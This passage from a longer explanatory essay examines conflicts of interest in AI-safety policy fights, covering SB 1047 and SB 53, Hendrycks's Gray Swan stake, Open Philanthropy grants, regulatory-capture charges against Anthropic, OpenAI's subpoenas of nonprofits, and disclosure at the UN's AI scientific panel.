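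Gorrell also claimed that the lobbying arm had written the bill "in all but name". Nathan Calvin, who worked there, had told a podcast in May that it gave technical advice and that Wiener and his staff made the final decisions. Pirate Wires later corrected its initial report that a new state agency would be able to choose the auditors. The correction weakened Gorrell's warning that Gray Swan might end up controlling how the state enforced its safety standards, but the warning stayed in the article.

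Hendrycks answered that the audits would resemble an accounting firm's work, checking that a developer had done what it promised, not whether its testing was any good. He wrote that Gray Swan had no plan to offer such audits and that, as an adviser, he was not involved in any. Gorrell pointed out that the company's website called Hendrycks a cofounder as well as an adviser. Gorrell also argued that an auditor would need test results, which a tool like Gray Swan's Shade could supply.

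On 25 July, Gray Swan (2024) stated that it had no position on the bill, would not become an auditing company and would not design products to meet the audit requirements. The statement addressed the audits but not Gorrell's better point about testing tools, which developers might have bought more of if the bill had passed.

SB 1047 would probably have brought Gray Swan only modest extra sales. The bill would have covered few companies at first, and the largest had already promised the White House that they would test their models. Gray Swan was also finding customers without the bill, including the UK government, under a contract worth about £129,000. Its interest in the bill was real but indirect, much like World Labs' interest on the other side.

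The company announced in the same statement that Hendrycks would divest his entire stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid adviser. Scott Alexander, who supported the bill, valued the shares at about $20 million on his blog Astral Codex Ten and wrote that Hendrycks had given them away. Gray Swan gave no figure, and any valuation of a newly launched startup is partly a guess.

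Hendrycks told TechCrunch that he had divested to send a clear signal. If the "billionaire VC opposition" wanted to show that its motives were pure, he said, "let them follow suit". No prominent opponent is known to have divested or answered him directly. The closest thing to an answer came in December, when Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) admitted to a bias.

The opponents would have had to give up more than Hendrycks did. He could give up his shares in Gray Swan and keep his main job, but Li would have had to give up the company she ran, and a venture capitalist cannot stop owning stakes in startups without changing profession. They could still have taken a smaller step, such as disclosing their holdings whenever they argued against the bill.

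Hendrycks's divestment also came too late to affect his testimony of 2 July. Gorrell did not report whether he had told the committee about Gray Swan. If he had not, the omission was worse than Li's in one respect. Gray Swan was still secret when Hendrycks testified, whereas a legislator could have read about World Labs in the business press by the time Li's article appeared.

Hendrycks's other company roles paid almost nothing. Goldman (2024), in *Elon Musk’s xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*, reported that he had advised Musk's company since 2023 for $1 a year and had now joined Scale AI, which labels training data, for $12 a year. He held no equity in either. The xAI role gave him access to Musk, who endorsed SB 1047 in August 2024. Alexander thought Hendrycks deserved much of the credit for the endorsement. If so, he influenced the company rather than the other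 way round.

### The donors behind the safety groups

Pirate Wires also reported that the Center for AI Safety had received about $10 million from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy's money came mainly from Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz. The grantmaker published its grants, but few people who heard the center's arguments would have looked for this one.

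Chris Lengerich's Context Fund made a broader accusation in *Alternative to SB 1047*, a letter to Wiener. It claimed that the bill's sponsors had "cherry-picked views from the people they've funded", and that their key writings often appeared on blogs whose readers had the same funders, bypassing review at the main machine learning conferences.

If that is right, the opinions of researchers who share a funder are no more independent of each other than the signatures on a trade group's letter. But the sponsors' grants cannot explain all of the bill's support, since its supporters included Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Alexander pointed out that the actors were mostly concerned about AI copying their voices and taking their jobs.

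Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, a cofounder of Skype who has funded AI safety work for years, were both early investors in Anthropic, so a critic could also suspect them of paying nonprofits to promote laws that would help their investment. Tallinn has played down the power of investors. Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*, a summary of a 2026 panel on which he warned about superintelligence, lists "the limited influence of investors" among the points discussed.

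That remark does not settle whether an investor's holdings affect what he chooses to fund, but the history of SB 1047 counts against the suspicion that they do. The sponsors wanted a stricter bill than Anthropic did, and Anthropic said nothing favorable about the bill until it had obtained amendments. A group working for Anthropic's shareholders would have had little reason to start with a bill the company disliked.

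### Anthropic and regulatory capture

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture. According to *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, a TechCrunch report, Sacks alleged that the company was frightening people to get laws passed that would benefit it and bury smaller startups in paperwork. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that startups were among its most important customers, so it had no reason to harm them. He added that SB 53, which Anthropic supported, exempted companies with revenue under $500 million.

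That is a good answer to Sacks, because the law required almost nothing of the firms he was worried about. It is less useful against LeCun, who made a similar charge in November, just after Anthropic reported that hackers backed by the Chinese state had used its model Claude in a series of attacks. LeCun wrote on X that the company was scaring everyone with "dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence.

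A revenue exemption does not protect a large publisher of open models such as Meta. But LeCun's fear made more sense for SB 1047 than for SB 53, which such a publisher can obey while giving its models away.

Alexander thought SB 1047 had disproved the capture theory, since OpenAI, Meta and Google all opposed a bill that supposedly served large AI companies. Their opposition shows that the large companies did not jointly want the bill, but a single company could still have gained from it. Anthropic had already published a safety policy, so a law requiring one would cost it less than a rival that had to write one. The advantage is probably small for companies of that size, and the law would still give regulators new powers over Anthropic.

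Some people on the safety side have made the opposite complaint. A 2024 LessWrong post, *What is up with Anthropic's public communications?*, criticized Anthropic for joining groups that opposed SB 1047 and for advocating almost nothing beyond voluntary commitments and optional tests. A company can't easily be both the bill's hidden beneficiary and one of the reasons it struggled. The more ordinary explanation is that Anthropic wanted some regulation, preferably light and close to what it already did.

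By late 2026 the charge had grown to cover the leading US labs as a group. Stokel-Walker (2026) observed in the Tom's Hardware article *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that the labs were warning of risk just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models were eroding their commercial edge. On this view, safety rules may be a convenient way to control the market.

The timing suggests a commercial motive, but many of the warnings predate the competition. Amodei, for example, told the US Senate in 2023 that people might lose control of AI models. A commercial motive is easier to suspect in proposals that mainly burden competitors, such as the measures Anthropic favors against rivals that train on American models' output. It is harder to suspect in the case of SB 53, because Anthropic has to obey that law itself.

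### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI used a lawsuit to look into who funds its critics. Musk had sued the company over its departure from its original nonprofit mission, and Encode, the youth group that had co-sponsored SB 1047, filed a brief on his side. During the case, OpenAI sent subpoenas, legal orders to hand over documents, to Encode and six other nonprofits that had criticized it. TechCrunch, citing NBC News, reported that OpenAI wanted their communications about Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. OpenAI also asked Encode about its support for SB 53.

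Calvin, who had moved to Encode, received a subpoena of his own. So did Tyler Johnston, the only employee of the Midas Project, which had published a 50-page report on OpenAI's history. On 19 August 2025, Johnston's roommate texted to say that a man was at their door with legal papers, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came* (Field, 2025).

According to Fortune's *A 3 person policy non profit that worked on California's AI* (2025), Johnston would gladly have told OpenAI that Musk did not fund him, and would have answered "Man I wish." But he objected that the company had in practice demanded a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public the project had talked to about OpenAI's restructuring.

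Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas as an ordinary part of the Musk lawsuit. He wrote that Encode's funding was not "fully disclosed" and that its support for Musk raised fair questions about whether it was working with OpenAI's competitors. He also said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only submitted comments on making it consistent with other standards, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*.

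OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary accused the groups of dodging the question of "who is really funding them". Calvin replied that OpenAI seemed unable to believe that Encode's staff "actually care about this". The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* reports both remarks. In *OpenAI #15*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the supposed links to Musk and Zuckerberg an imaginary conspiracy.

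Supporters of AI bills ask trade groups the same question O'Leary asked, and Encode would have been in a stronger position had it published a full list of its donors. But a request for every conversation with journalists and legislators goes far beyond funding. OpenAI could hire lawyers, while Encode had a staff of three and the Midas Project had one. Even if the subpoenas exposed no conflict, they could lead small groups that fear a similar demand to avoid criticizing the company. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* reported that the subpoenas were still unsettling nonprofit leaders after OpenAI finished its restructuring in October 2025.

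### The UN's scientific panel

Scientists who advise governments have also faced these accusations. The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. The members elected Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. The panel reports on evidence and does not write rules, but governments rely on its judgment, so the Institute of Medicine's definition applies to its members as much as to Newsom's advisers.

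On 25 September 2026 the British news site Byline Times published an investigation, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026), which reported that the supposedly independent panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies it assesses. For example, the first donors to Bengio's nonprofit LawZero included Open Philanthropy, which had earlier given money to OpenAI, and Tallinn, who had invested in Anthropic.

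According to Ahmed's headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. Under the Institute of Medicine's definition, that is not an admission of bias. The UN General Assembly (2025) had expected conflicts and required candidates to disclose financial, professional and personal interests when they applied, and members to keep disclosing them after their appointment. Kahl (2026) wrote in *One Expert, Many Seats* that the UN assessed these declarations before nominating anyone and agreed on safeguards where necessary, including recusal from certain decisions.

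The UN answers the public's questions less fully. Its *FAQ* says disclosure helps keep the panel's advice impartial, but the panel's first report did not include the declarations of interest. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) noted in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the report named its funders, the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but gave no amounts or conditions.

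Tucker and colleagues did not treat this as evidence of capture or doubt the members' integrity. They pointed to the European Medicines Agency, which publishes each expert's declaration in a searchable database. The UN's climate panel keeps declarations confidential but has a standing committee to review them. The General Assembly created no such committee for its AI panel. Member states could not agree on detailed procedures and settled for a vague resolution, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

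Not all of the panel's ties favor alarm. Three days before Ahmed's article, panel member Joelle Barral, a Google DeepMind executive, told AFP that "investing in fear is not that helpful", as quoted in New Vision's *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026). AFP named her employer, so readers could consider it when judging her remark. The European Union's scientific panel on AI, on which Bengio also sits, excludes anyone who works for an AI provider, but the UN chose to include people from industry.

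Salvaggio (2026) made a different criticism in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, arguing that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who build and train the systems, and that governments may copy the omission into their policies. Readers can compare that claim with the panel's report without knowing anyone's finances.

### Four questions for each side

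The table applies the same four questions to five opponents and three supporters. The answers concern SB 1047, except those for the AI Alliance, whose letter was about the RAISE Act.

| Who | Tie when they spoke | Effect of the bill on its value | Stated where the audience met the argument? | Response when challenged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fei-Fei Li | Founder of World Labs, which a16z backed; partner at Radical Ventures | Probably lowered slightly, through investors and suppliers | No | No known public reply |
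| Yann LeCun | Chief AI scientist at Meta | Lowered, if Meta kept releasing larger open models | Yes, in most press reports | Kept his view, including after he left Meta |
| Andrew Ng | Head of AI Fund; Amazon director | Unclear, since his interests pointed in different directions | Rarely | No known reply about his ties; accused safety lobbyists of seeking money |
| a16z | Holdings in nearly 100 AI companies | Lowered | Yes, in its own letters | Defended its arguments; Casado later admitted a bias |
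| AI Alliance | Meta and IBM as founders | Lowered for Meta | No, the letter named neither company | No known public reply |
| Dan Hendrycks | Cofounder and shareholder of Gray Swan | Possibly raised, through sales of testing tools | Not known; Gray Swan was still secret when he testified | Denied any plan to sell audits, then gave up his shares |
| Yoshua Bengio | Professor and founder of the research institute Mila; no known shares at stake | No direct effect | No known company tie to state | Later questions were about public grants, and British ministers answered some of them |
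| Anthropic | The bill would have regulated the company itself | Raised its costs, with a possible advantage over less prepared rivals | Yes, it wrote in its own name | Amodei denied seeking regulatory capture |

Li and Hendrycks were in similar positions. Each had cofounded a young company that had not yet launched, each spoke about SB 1047 as an expert, and the bill's effect on each company was indirect. They responded differently. Hendrycks gave up his valuable shares and kept supporting the bill, which is good evidence that he would have supported it without them. But he gave them up only after a journalist raised the matter, and his doing so is not evidence that the bill was sound.

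Bengio's row in the table would be different if it described 2026. In April 2025 the British government announced a £720,000 contract for Mila, awarded without competition, to support a report on AI safety that he chaired. He later joined the advisory board of the Alignment Project, a British research program that awarded LawZero up to £697,756. Kahl reported that, in answer to a question in the House of Lords, a minister said the board had no role in choosing grants and the money was for LawZero's staff costs and overheads. The answer did not cover what interests board members had declared or whether anyone had stepped aside.

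Kahl directed these questions at the institutions and made no allegation against Bengio. The money came long after August 2024, when Bengio answered Li in *Fortune*, so it cannot explain his support for SB 1047. But if he argues for a bill today, his role at LawZero should appear beside his name. The United Nations lists the role in *Panel Members*.

### Whether the accusers disclose their own ties

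Pirate Wires did not meet the standard it applied to Hendrycks. Gorrell's article does not mention that the site's founder, Mike Solana, was also chief marketing officer of Founders Fund, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. Solana was open about the job, but Li's connection to World Labs was also public after the press reports of that summer.

Sacks had kept an interest in his venture capital firm, Craft Ventures, under an ethics waiver that the White House published. His post about Anthropic complained of harm to startups, the kind of company Craft invests in, but did not mention the firm. This omission is more serious than an ordinary investor's because he was a government official with a duty to the public.

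When LeCun accused Anthropic of trying to destroy open source, his readers knew he was Meta's chief AI scientist. Fewer of them would have known that he was about to leave and start a company committed to open source. Ng did not mention that he ran an investment fund when he suggested that AI safety lobbying enriched a few people.

OpenAI's interest was obvious, since it was the defendant in the lawsuit. It demanded that critics reveal their donors, yet its president supports Leading the Future, whose nonprofit affiliate does not name its donors. Lengerich was more open than most about having an interest, since the Context Fund letter to Wiener stated that it came "from the investing perspective".

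The best example of disclosure is the article by Tucker and colleagues, where the disclosures appear on the same page as the argument. It ends with a note that co-author Virginia Dignum sat on the UN body that recommended creating the panel, and that EU and Wallenberg Foundation grants support their laboratory. The editors of Tech Policy Press added that the site had received money from the Omidyar Network, whose fund also supports the panel.

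Supporters of the bills have a mixed record too. Around the time his own company was preparing to launch, Hendrycks told Bloomberg that venture capitalists would oppose the bill whatever was in it. Encode complained that members of Congress were repeating industry talking points, but if Kwon was right, its own funding was not fully public. When Wiener's office promoted SB 53, it left out Li's tie to World Labs, which supporters had criticized Li for omitting a year earlier.

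Garrison Lovely, who made the fullest charge against Li, was a journalist with no obvious stake in a company the bill affected. Alexander disclosed that a former girlfriend had helped interest a state senator in AI risk, and that his account relied on anonymous sources who supported SB 1047. But he treated the two founders differently. He repeated Lovely's complaint that nobody had mentioned Li's startup, but blamed "trolls" for the complaint about Hendrycks's shares.

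### Grants, salaries and shares

Shares are the most direct of the three ties, because their value can change with the bill whether or not the owner says anything. If SB 1047 had made Gray Swan 5 percent more valuable, Hendrycks would have gained $1 million, on Alexander's figure. If Li owned a tenth of a $1 billion company, a 1 percent fall would have cost her the same amount. Those percentages are invented, but they show why the size of a holding matters as much as the bill's effect on the company. Selling the shares ends the interest, except for any loyalty to old colleagues.

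An employee's salary usually stays the same when a bill passes, but publicly disagreeing with an employer is risky at a nonprofit as well as at Meta. A policy adviser at a safety group who decided a bill was harmful would have trouble keeping the job, and so would a company lobbyist who decided it was sound. Hendrycks's $1 from xAI creates no such pressure, though he might still value the access that came with it.

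A grant gives the recipient no share of a company's profits. The Center for AI Safety would have kept its $10 million whether Newsom signed or vetoed SB 1047. But an organization that depends on grants needs more of them, and a funder worried about extinction is unlikely to renew support for a group that no longer shares that worry.

A donor with strong beliefs can influence research as effectively as one with shares. Some supporters regard philanthropic money as harmless because the donor does not expect a profit, but that is only a reason to worry less about greed. Counting a professor's grant from Google as a conflict while ignoring a nonprofit's grant from Open Philanthropy is also inconsistent. The Google grant has an additional problem, since the bill may affect Google's business. Moskovitz and Tallinn had a milder version of that problem through their investments in Anthropic.

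Grants and shareholdings should be disclosed in the same way, even though they deserve different weight. On a disclosure form like the one medical editors use, Hendrycks would have listed both his funding from Open Philanthropy and his stake in Gray Swan.
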